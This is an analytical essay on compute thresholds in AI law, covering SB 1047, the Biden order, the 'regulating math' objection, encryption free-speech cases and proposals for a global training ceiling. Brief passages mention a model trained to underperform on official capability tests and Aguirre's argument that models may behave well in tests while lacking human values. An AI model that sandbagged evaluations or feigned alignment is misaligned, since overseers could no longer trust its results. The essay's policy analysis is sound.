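An opponent who says a rule forbids mathematics has to identify a calculation that the rule stops. Only the early versions of SB 1047 came close to such a ban, because they required developers to hold off training while an unreasonable risk remained. It is much easier to show that a rule burdens research, since any paperwork does that, so the important questions are how heavy the burden is and who carries it.

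The order put a light burden on the companies directly subject to it, which the Commerce Department estimated at about two months of one employee's time a year. Opponents worried more about what the order would lead to. Sinofsky counted 29 senior officials with a role in overseeing AI and argued that only the largest companies could deal with them all. Andreessen called the order's directives "quite benign" but worried about the roughly 15 agencies it had invited into the field. Both complaints were about the number of regulators and had little to do with the 10^26 threshold.

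Andreessen Horowitz made its fullest case on burdens against SB 1047. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer post by one of the firm's partners dated 19 June, argued that:

- developers would have to prove a negative, namely that nobody could use their model for any of the listed dangers;
- they would answer for the misdeeds of people who modified their models, as if a carmaker had to pay for every crash in a customised car;
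- the cost test was unclear, because nobody knew whether it included salaries, data, earlier training runs or human feedback;
- large companies would use their lawyers and lobbyists to shape these definitions, while startups moved away and open-source research collapsed.

Some of this was out of date when the firm published it. The amendments of 5 June had already lowered the standard of proof, and their cost test counted only compute, not salaries or data. Midha's prediction that the threshold would soon cover small developers applied to the performance test, which the same amendments had deleted. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accused the firm of repeatedly spreading untruths to kill the bill.

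The post also includes a mistaken remark by Midha's interviewer, who said that Apple's Macintosh G4, a desktop computer of the 1990s, would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's parameters. The G4 performed roughly a billion operations a second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach 10^26 operations. The interviewer had again confused the total number of operations with the number per second. The remark may be a garbled memory of the 1999 export rules, which did restrict sales of the G4 to some countries because of its speed.

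The argument about open models is the best part of Midha's case. Companies such as Meta and Mistral publish their weights, and startups build on them. If a publisher is held responsible for what others do with its model, it may decide not to publish the weights. Startups would then lose the models they build on, even though no clause in the bill applies to them. A table of who has duties under the law, like the one above for four developers, doesn't show this loss. The August amendments eased the problem, but a cautious company might still have withheld its weights.

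This is a serious argument about research, but it does not depend on arithmetic. It would be just as serious if the bill had used a different trigger, such as a company's revenue.

### The number and the harm

On a podcast in the summer of 2024, Horowitz asked about the 10^26 threshold, in a remark quoted by ABC News: "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" Midha compared the operations used to train a model to the steel used to make a car, which helps to tell a sedan from a truck but reveals little about what either can do. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that science did not clearly support compute as a proxy for risk.

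Sinofsky argued from engineering, where programmers learn to dread "hard-coded" limits, fixed numbers written into a system that someone later has to remove. He imagined regulators who noticed that the largest spreadsheets had 255 rows and concluded that anything bigger would be too complex for the human mind, when the limit came only from the hardware. He added that anyone could get around such a rule, and that it would divert innovation for no reason. He compared the 10^26 threshold to the old export limits on encryption key length.

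The cancer question is a strong objection to a cap. A law that forbade training above 10^26 would stop beneficial models along with harmful ones, unless an official granted an exception. The order would have allowed the cancer model to be trained, while requiring its developer to report it and hand over its test results. Those tests would have been useful because a model that understood biology well enough to cure cancer might also help someone make a pathogen. SB 1047 would have required more work from the developer, but it would have kept the model off the market only if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

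Horowitz's question has more force against the order's much lower biological threshold, which he did not mention. A laboratory looking for a cancer treatment might well train on DNA or protein sequences, so that threshold could have imposed the paperwork on a university group. A month of an employee's time is a real burden for such a group.

Midha's steel comparison also works for the other side. Many countries require a special licence to drive vehicles above a certain weight. Weight doesn't show whether a driver is careful or what the truck is carrying, but it is a reasonable way to choose who needs extra training. A threshold that triggers paperwork can track harm much less closely than one that triggers a prohibition. The comparison becomes less accurate over time, however, because a ten-tonne truck does as much damage in a crash today as it did thirty years ago, while developers get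 more capability from 10^26 operations as their methods improve.

Sinofsky said he had "no idea" where the number came from, but guessed that large AI companies had suggested figures that would not disturb their own plans. The Commerce Department's finding that virtually no model in use exceeded 10^26 is consistent with his guess. It is equally consistent with officials wanting to cover the next generation of models and leave existing ones alone. Sinofsky offered no evidence that would distinguish between these explanations.

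Elsewhere in the essay he complained that weaker models of any size could already do the things the order was meant to guard against, and that the internet could too. If weaker models can do those things, a threshold of 10^26 is too high to protect anybody, which supports a different rule as much as it supports no rule. Only the claim that models add nothing to what a search engine provides supports leaving them unregulated, which comes back to Casado's question about marginal risk.

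### The encryption cases

Sinofsky recalled a T-shirt printed with encryption code that American law treated as a munition. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It feared that strong encryption abroad would stop its intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. The rules applied to software as well as machines, and they counted posting code on the internet as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it. Exporters needed a licence for code on a floppy disk but not for the same code printed on paper.

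Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, partly as a political joke. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short code, so he showed how to build encryption out of a hash function. He asked the State Department whether he could publish, and it replied that he would need a licence for the program, his English instructions and an academic paper containing equations. After he sued, the department conceded that the paper did not need one.

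In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to state ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish equations would plainly be a "prior restraint", a rule that stops speech before it happens, which American courts treat as the worst kind of censorship. The majority found that the licence for code was one too. It also objected that officials had unlimited discretion and that an applicant could wait indefinitely without ever reaching a court.

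This is the closest any American court has come to the idea that the government may not regulate mathematics, but the judges emphasised that their decision was narrow. They wrote that "much" software is surely not expressive, and they expressed no view on object code, the ones and zeros into which a computer translates a program before running it. They also accepted that an ordinary law, such as a building permit rule, is not a prior restraint, even though an official could abuse it to stop a newspaper from building a printing plant. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and noted that the export rules covered hardware too.

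Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the printed chapter of his textbook freely, but might need a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said that code's practical function should be weighed in deciding how far the government may regulate it. The government has to show that the harm is real and that the rule would directly reduce it, but national security can outweigh free speech.

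Neither case ended with a lasting ruling on the export rules. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court because the government had relaxed the rules. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) reports that the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger group of judges and withdrew its opinion, and that the government then settled. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that the source code of a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it.

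### From publishing code to training a model

Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their programs, which the export rules already let them run at home. Compute thresholds instead leave people free to publish the code for training a model and attach duties to running it on a huge scale. Even on a generous reading, the two cases therefore protect textbooks, algorithms and training scripts, but do not settle whether training runs are protected.

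SB 1047 came closest to the encryption rules in its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. For an open model, release means publishing the weights. Unlike the export rules, the ban did not require an official to approve a release first. A court would also have had to decide whether weights count as speech, and Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that they usually do not. Programmers read source code, but nobody can tell what a model means by reading billions of numbers, so weights resemble object code, which the Ninth Circuit did not rule on.

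He borrows a warning about the reasoning in *Junger* from another law professor, Orin Kerr. If an act is speech because it conveys information about itself, then every act is speech. Handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, and robbing a bank teaches a lot about bank robbery. The same warning applies to training. A developer learns a great deal from a run of 10^26 operations, but an engineer also learns a great deal from building a bridge and still needs a permit.

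Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, makes the best case on the other side in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He names both the Biden order and SB 1047.

1. A language model's weights are data that represent a huge collection of human speech.
2. People choose that collection, and their choices shape the model's view of the world. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would differ greatly from one trained on MSNBC.
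3. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court indicated that compiling other people's speech is itself expression, even when algorithms do much of the work.
4. Illegibility makes no difference, since nobody can read the raw data of a digital photograph either.
5. A law aimed at the size of language models is therefore like a law on the resolution of images. It has to pass "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling purpose and a rule drawn narrowly to serve it.

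Rozenshtein and Paradis take nearly opposite positions. Rozenshtein protects the human-readable code but not the weights, while Paradis protects the weights and thinks governments have more freedom to regulate the algorithms. Paradis is persuasive about curation, and a rule telling developers which texts to train on would surely be in legal trouble. His extension of that argument to the size of a training run is harder to accept. A threshold of 10^26 operations applies equally to the Fox model, the MSNBC model and a model trained on no text at all, so it looks more like the building permit than the licence to publish equations. He could answer that courts would still be suspicious of a law requiring safety reports on every film with a budget above $100 million, even though that law would also ignore content.

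Whichever of them is right, Paradis's argument does not support the slogan. He limits it to language models and assumes that a model of protein folding has only the protection that scientific data has. Both kinds of model run on the same matrix multiplication, so in his argument the extra protection comes from the language and the editorial choices. Later writers on his side also start from those choices. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, defends developers' selection of training data and of the goals they train a model to follow. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, makes an argument that Anthropic had not made in court, based on the company's practice of training its Claude models on a written "constitution" of values.

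No court appears to have applied *Bernstein* or *Junger* to the training of an AI model. Neither SB 1047 nor the order's reporting rule ever took effect, so judges had little to rule on. In mid-2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, was still asking which facts would make a good test case and who outside the AI companies could bring one. He considered these the most important legal questions in AI and wanted his allies to move beyond "code is speech".

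The litigation so far concerns disclosure. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test of whether a state can make AI companies publish information about their models. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. A developer therefore has a more promising complaint about compelled speech than about arithmetic against a law like SB 1047, which required a public safety plan. The compelled-speech complaint would also apply to a disclosure law with no compute threshold.

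## The case that a threshold is a filter, not a ban

Supporters of compute thresholds answer the charge by pointing out that almost every AI developer trains models with far fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule that starts at that number exempts all of these developers, and no official has to inspect their work to decide that they are harmless.

Scott Wiener made this argument to his bill's opponents in a letter of 1 July 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He called the threshold "a clear way to exclude" models that, on the evidence then available, could not cause critical harm. Y Combinator had complained that 10^26 might not reflect the risks of future models. Wiener said he understood the concern, but replied that testers had already checked the models then public for highly hazardous abilities. None of those models had used 10^26 operations,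 he said, so a model above the threshold would have used more than any yet tested.

He also wrote that SB 1047 neither required a licence to train a model nor banned models above a certain size. That was true when he wrote the letter, but only because of the June amendments.

Anthony Aguirre defended the number more modestly. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, he said that by general consensus it was "sort of the best thing we have" for picking out models capable enough to be dangerous. He granted that thresholds did not capture exactly what the people who set them wanted, but called it "a poor argument" to conclude that governments should therefore do nothing.

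### Why compute makes a usable filter

Heim and Koessler worked out the argument in detail. In their view, training compute was the most suitable measure available in 2024 for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because it has six useful properties:

- It tracks ability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable.
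- It is a single number, which a developer can calculate cheaply from the model's design or from hardware records.
- It is hard to cut without a loss. With methods held fixed, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model.
- A developer can estimate it before training starts, so a government can ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, while training is under way.
- Outsiders can check it. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the data or the design.
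- It tracks cost. A run of 10^26 operations costs about ten times as much as one of 10^25, so the duties fall on developers who can afford them.

The last property appealed to people worried about competition. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that a high threshold automatically exempts smaller developers. Encode (2025), an advocacy group, made the same argument for SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047.

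Heim and Koessler admitted that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute predicts a model's error, the error predicts its abilities, and the abilities predict the danger, but none of these links is tight. If each had a strong correlation of 0.8, and nothing else tied compute to danger, the correlation between compute and danger would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. The last link is especially loose, because danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

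They concluded that a cruder measure should trigger a lighter and more provisional duty. An operation count can determine who has to notify the government and test a model, but the test results should determine which safeguards the model needs. European law already works this way for websites. An online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates for society, but the law doesn't ban it from having that many users.

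The Biden order passes this test easily, since it asked only for reports. The EU AI Act mostly passes, because a developer above 10^25 operations can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. SB 1047 fits less well. Its final text tied safeguards to the developer's own assessment of risk, but it required a yearly audit and a means of shutdown for every covered model, even one that tests showed to be harmless. The exemption that the Assembly committee removed in June 2024 would have given developers of such models a way out of these requirements.

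Heim and Koessler also admitted that it was unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. As methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given ability, so regulators must lower the threshold to keep covering the same abilities. But better methods and cheaper chips also let smaller developers build such models, and keeping those developers exempt requires raising it.

### Critics who wanted different rules

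The Associated Press reported that critics attacked the thresholds as arbitrary and as "an attempt by governments to regulate math". These are separate complaints, since a threshold can be arbitrary because it picks out the wrong models, whether or not it regulates math.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) made the fullest technical case against compute thresholds. Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued that no government had justified choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over some other number, and that researchers were bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models were also improving fast. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

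These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look. They count parameters rather than training operations, and a small model trained on a lot of text uses more compute than its size suggests. They also compare newer models with older ones, which shows that methods improve, not that compute has stopped mattering. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that, although smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

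Two of her other points are harder to answer. First, if two developers use the same amount of compute but only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, both models count as equally risky under the threshold. Second, the order's biological threshold had already proved unreliable. A model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but did not seem more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training material.

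Hooker proposed that governments rank models each year on an index of several measures, including compute, and examine the top 5 to 10%. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on her essay, also recommended moving thresholds, clearer counting rules and other ways of choosing models. Her ranking has a drawback that she gave little attention to. Officials would need information about lower-ranked models to identify the top ones, so many developers exempt under a fixed threshold would have to report something.

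Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told the Associated Press that the measure had emerged in "good faith" but was becoming obsolete. He said developers were doing more with less compute, and a widely used product could do more harm than a larger experimental model. He wanted higher standards for the models with the most impact on society.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on similar grounds. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. A legislature could have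 addressed both complaints, that the bill covered too few models and too many uses, but only with a much longer law.

The blogger Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that if a state lets companies develop dangerous systems and then restricts their uses, it has no way to enforce the restrictions on users, let alone on the systems themselves. But Newsom had not rejected rules for developers. He wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

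Hooker, Jernite and Newsom all wanted governments to look at models that SB 1047 would have missed, and some of their remedies would have reached more developers than the bill. If a threshold misses dangerous small models, lawmakers can lower it or add a second test. But if the charge of banning mathematics is an objection to counting arithmetic at all, no threshold would be acceptable. Wiener complained in his letter that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had offered a realistic alternative. That was a little unfair to the investors as a group, since Andreessen thought existing law already covered most uses of AI, and Casado later accepted new rules for new kinds of risk. But neither man wanted a better way of choosing which models to test.

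### How the proxy weakened

In the summer of 2024, Heim and Koessler expected any loosening of the link between compute and ability to be gradual. They doubted that improvements made after pre-training would let a model skip whole generations. That September, OpenAI released o1, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering and did much better than other leading models at mathematics and programming. The far smaller o1-mini also did much better than many of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, judge that o1-mini almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition of a covered model. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

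Models like these do better when they spend more compute on inference, which means running a finished model to get an answer. A training threshold does not count that compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for the exchange rate, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

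A model trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, could use 10,000 times the usual compute on a question. The formula then gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, six times the threshold.

The gain has limits. An answer that normally costs one cent would cost $100, so nobody would run a popular chatbot this way. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Many techniques also stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference, although Ord reports that companies were quickly raising that limit. The expense is less of a safeguard against someone trying to break into a power grid, who may need only a few good answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical survey, described inference compute as "roughly substitutable with training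 compute" for hard reasoning tasks.

How well a threshold works depends largely on who uses the extra compute. If a developer uses long inference runs to write better training material for its next model, the European Commission's method counts that compute, and a threshold works much as before. If customers use the compute after release, it doesn't count toward any training threshold.

Distillation also weakens the compute count. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, developers can transfer the abilities of large reasoning models to much smaller ones, often with better results than training the small model directly. Defenders can partly answer that someone first had to train the large model. If its developer crossed the threshold and tested it, the government has some warning of what the smaller models might do. This answer fails if the large model's developer was outside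 the law's reach, or if the smaller model inherits the large one's abilities without its safeguards.

Some designs also need less compute from the start. *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, cites Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For models of the same size, that means less than a sixth of the operations. The two lawyers also worry that a developer might stop training just short of the threshold to avoid the duties, and release a model with more errors than it would otherwise have had.

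Some capable models fall below the threshold, but a growing number exceed it. Grok 3 was the first to exceed 10^26 operations, in February 2025, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028. These may come from fewer than 81 companies, since the largest developers release several models a year, but a filter meant for a handful of systems would by then catch many that were no longer unusual.

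### Triggers other than compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that law routinely uses proxies, but think a model is the wrong thing to measure. They would apply the rules to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or on compute, which they expect to be five to ten American firms. The rules would cover a firm's small models as well as its large ones, and dangers not tied to any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems.

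A company trigger would also let lawmakers avoid some awkward questions about how to count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether operations count twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and what "training" means for a model that keeps learning after release. They also imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, and a developer that uses the design to train a successor below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, so a model covered in one might be exempt in another.

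*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom Newsom convened after the veto, warns that a threshold based on company size could catch a large, established firm in another industry that was only trying AI out. Counting only AI spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, reduces the problem, but accountants then have to decide which spending is for AI. A small firm that distilled a dangerous model cheaply would escape altogether. California's SB 53 later combined compute with company size, keeping the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserving its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

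Maldonado prefers to measure what models can do, and wants Congress to direct a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write a definition based on dangerous abilities and update it regularly. This is closest to what everyone in the debate cares about, but Heim and Koessler had already explained why it makes a poor first filter. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score a great deal, and testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the official test. Above all, a developer would have to test a model to learn whether the law required tests, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The California Chamber of Commerce made this last complaint about the certificate SB 1047 required before training.

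Heim and Koessler therefore wanted to use compute to decide who must test, and then use the test results to decide what must follow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reached a similar view a year later. It advised against using training compute alone, but found that compute might still be the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost.

### Repairing the count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to make a model more capable while keeping its official compute count low, and proposes a legal rule to address each one.

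| Technique | How it escapes the count | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | The Biden order did not say whether later training counted | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Learning from an existing model, as in distillation | The new model needs far less training of its own | Assume a saving of up to ten times |
| Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | The new model inherits part of its training | Assume a saving of 20% to 76% |
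| Extra inference | Thresholds count only training | Treat 100 to 1,000 times more inference as worth about 100 times more training |

The distillation rule would count a model distilled with 2 × 10^25 operations as if it had used up to 2 × 10^26, which could put it over the American threshold. The rule for enlarged models is harder to apply. It would credit a developer who used 5 × 10^25 operations with about 6 × 10^25 at the low end of the range and 2 × 10^26 at the high end, so whether the law applied would depend on the choice of estimate. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

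*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could hide large parts of their work if the law let them leave abandoned branches of a project or computations they had to repeat out of their compute totals. It also recommends counting the larger model used in distillation.

Each repair makes the count a better guide to ability but a worse filter, because Heim and Koessler valued compute partly as a single number that a developer could work out in advance. Including inference causes the most trouble. Ord notes that the present thresholds are meant to pick out dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of them, and that a total including inference would depend on how people used the model. It would also bring customers' own calculations into a legal count, which is much closer to what opponents mean by regulating mathematics than the Biden order's training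 threshold is.

Ord tentatively suggests keeping 10^26 for ordinary models and adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long inference. This would not affect customers. But 10^24 operations cost about $700,000 at the round figures used earlier, which many startups could afford, so a threshold that low would cover some of the companies that Wiener had promised to leave out.

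## The case for a legal ceiling on AI training

Officials use a threshold to choose which models to examine after a company has trained them. Some people who worry about advanced AI think that is too late, and want the law to forbid training above a set amount of compute.

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for a worldwide, indefinite ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* replied to an open letter that called for a six-month pause on large training runs. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the ceiling, but he wanted governments to "move it downward over the coming years" as training algorithms improved. Governments and armies would not be exempt.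 He might have exempted models trained only for biology, but would have dropped that exemption if it complicated matters.

He thought six months was far too short. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

### Why testing might come too late

Anthony Aguirre, who defended compute thresholds to the Associated Press, has also argued for a cap. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) starts from the claim that nobody knows how to control an AI system that outperforms experts at almost everything. Developers can reward and penalise a model's answers until it behaves well in tests, but they have no method, even in theory, for making it care about what people care about. Aguirre compares such a model to a psychopath who knows how to behave and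 does so when it suits him.

He thinks a perfectly obedient system would not solve the problem either, because rival governments and companies would see its owner as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy the system.

Supporters of a threshold would let developers train a model, test it and then decide what to do with it. Aguirre thinks that order is dangerous, because nobody can predict what a much larger model will be able to do before it is built. By then its developer has spent heavily and is under pressure to sell it, other people have a motive to steal it, and nobody can recall copies that get out. He therefore wants the law to apply before training starts.

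The same uncertainty helps Aguirre's opponents. If nobody can predict what a larger model will do, nobody can show that a training run of 10^26 or 10^27 operations would be dangerous, and a legislature usually wants some evidence before it bans something. Aguirre answers that waiting is the less serious mistake, because people can still build the system later, when they know how to do it safely, but may not be able to undo building it too soon.

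That answer is strongest if little is lost by waiting. Aguirre argues that models below the ceiling can deliver nearly all the benefits people want. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". AlphaFold is good evidence that narrow scientific models need little compute, but weaker evidence about research that depends on general ability, which companies seek through larger training runs.

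### Why the proposals count compute

Aguirre gives three reasons for capping compute rather than ability or risk. First, compute tracks what a general model can do, although he calls it a "very imperfect" proxy in his later work. Second, officials can count and audit it. Third, the hardware is scarce, because only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of those chips, and a handful of firms design them. He compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium.

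His plan would enforce a limit through the chips. First, the US president would ask companies to stop any training run above N, a number the essay leaves unspecified. Within a year, companies would have to register every run above a hundredth of N, and large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "custodian" to keep calculating. The United States, China and other chip-making countries would then agree on a binding limit, which a United Nations agency could enforce by withholding permission.

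Aguirre returned to the subject in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* explains how such chips could work. They could prove their location, refuse to connect to chips that are not on an approved list, or run only as many operations as a licence allows. Aguirre says only a few major companies would have to meet requirements, and the custodian would see how much computing took place but not the data or the model. He concedes in a footnote that, within a country, the scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", but he prefers that to governments taking over the AI companies' software. Opponents who fear government control of computing could fairly quote the footnote against him.

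### The numbers

*Taking control* (2023) recommended a global cap of 10^24 operations, with a multinational body to enforce it and to research how to control powerful systems. Developers of somewhat smaller models would have had to provide evidence that the models were safe. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023) proposed permits instead. A developer would need a national authority to approve its safety plan above 10^26 operations, and an international agency above 10^27. To release a model in the top tier, it would also need a formal proof that people could control the model and switch it off. Aguirre, who heads the institute, says that nobody knows how to build powerful systems that are reliably loyal, so this requirement would for now have amounted to a ban on releasing top-tier models.

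*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall 2024), a plan the consultancy Gladstone AI prepared for review by the US State Department, proposed a new agency with the power to license AI development. It based the agency's limits on "breakout" time, which is how long someone would take to train a model from scratch to match the best existing one. In its example, regulators aim for a breakout time of 18 months for GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train by the usual estimate, so about 560 H100 chips running at 80% of their peak speed would need roughly 18 months to match it. Regulators would therefore have to know who owned clusters of a few hundred chips.

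The full plan sorts models into tiers. The blogger Zvi writes in *On the Gladstone Report* that the second tier begins at 10^23 operations and the third at 10^24, and that above 10^25 the risk is too high for anyone to develop a model for now. One of the plan's authors replied beneath the essay that the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", because any concrete figure would soon be out of date. TIME, in a passage reprinted by the security news site OODA Loop, had said the agency could put the ban just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, whereas a limit of 10^25 would be below both.

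The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would allow training above 10^25 operations only if the developer could guarantee safety. ControlAI, another campaign group, would require a licence for training above the same threshold. Aguirre describes ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, as more centralised than his own, since it would put all of the most advanced AI development under one international organisation and rely on outright prohibitions. He endorses it too, but thinks it would need even more political will than his own would.

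The strictest proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would have a coalition of countries prohibit new training above 10^24 operations and monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10^23 operations on post-training, the later stages that improve a finished model.

| Proposal | Limit | What it covers | Who could allow more | Does the limit fall? |
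|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | None given | Training; large clusters would also shut down | Nobody | Yes, over the years |
| *Taking control*, 2023 | 10^24 | Training | Nobody; a multinational body enforces it | Set in advance |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Permits from 10^26 and 10^27 | Training and release | National authority, then international agency | No schedule |
| Aguirre, 2023 | N, a variable | Training and running speed | International agency | Agency may lower or raise it |
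| Harris and colleagues, 2024 | 10^25, as an example | Training | The agency sets the limit | Agency updates it |
| PauseAI, 2024 | 10^25 | Training and release | International agency, if safety is guaranteed | No schedule |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27, and 10^20 FLOP/s | Training and running speed | International agreement | Agency may lower or raise it |
| MIRI, 2025 | 10^24 | Training, research and clusters of more than 16 H100s | International body | Members may change it |

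A limit of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the American reporting threshold, and that much compute costs about $700,000. *Taking control* described it as around the size of ChatGPT. GPT-4, which was already on sale, had used about 20 times as much. By the time MIRI published its agreement in November 2025, Grok 3 had used more than a hundred times the limit. The agreement would let people keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones above the limit.

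PauseAI's proposed limit of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American threshold and about half of what GPT-4 used. PauseAI says it wants to stop models "more powerful than GPT-4", but under this limit a company repeating GPT-4's training run would have to guarantee safety first.

Only Aguirre's 2025 cap is above the American threshold, by a factor of ten, and he noted that no existing model had used that much compute. The cap would have allowed the $200 million training run that triggered every duty in SB 1047, and a company could have spent about $700 million on compute before reaching it. In an earlier essay, he set no figure for the cap but argued for stopping at about the level of GPT-4, which he put at roughly 10^25 operations. His proposed stopping point therefore rose about a hundredfold while the largest models grew.

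His 2025 cap counts more computation than the others. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would add up every calculation that could have affected a model's output, including the training of any larger model it learned from. This closes the gap that distillation leaves in the European Commission's method. The second limit, on running speed, exists because people cannot supervise a system that thinks far faster than they do. Like the first, it would bind the companies that run models, not their customers.

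### A ceiling that falls

Most of the proposals let an authority adjust the limit, but Yudkowsky made lowering it part of the demand. As methods improve, a fixed ceiling allows more capable models each year. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which developers needed 2.5 times less compute each year to reach the same performance. At that rate:

ceiling after t years = starting ceiling ÷ 2.5^t

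A ceiling of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 10^23 after five years and to about 10^21 after ten. By then, the student in the earlier table, who spends $1,000 on chips and uses 1.4 × 10^21 operations, would break the law. After 30 years, the shortest time Yudkowsky allowed for making AI safe, the ceiling would be about 10^13 operations, which an H100 does in a hundredth of a second.

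Language models may not follow the image-recognition trend, and no trend is likely to last 30 years. The calculation still shows that a falling ceiling eventually reaches ordinary computers unless methods improve more slowly. Aguirre concedes that if the trend held for the most capable systems, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long", and governments might then have to regulate by risk or ability instead. He regards the cap as a way to gain time and build institutions that could enforce something better.

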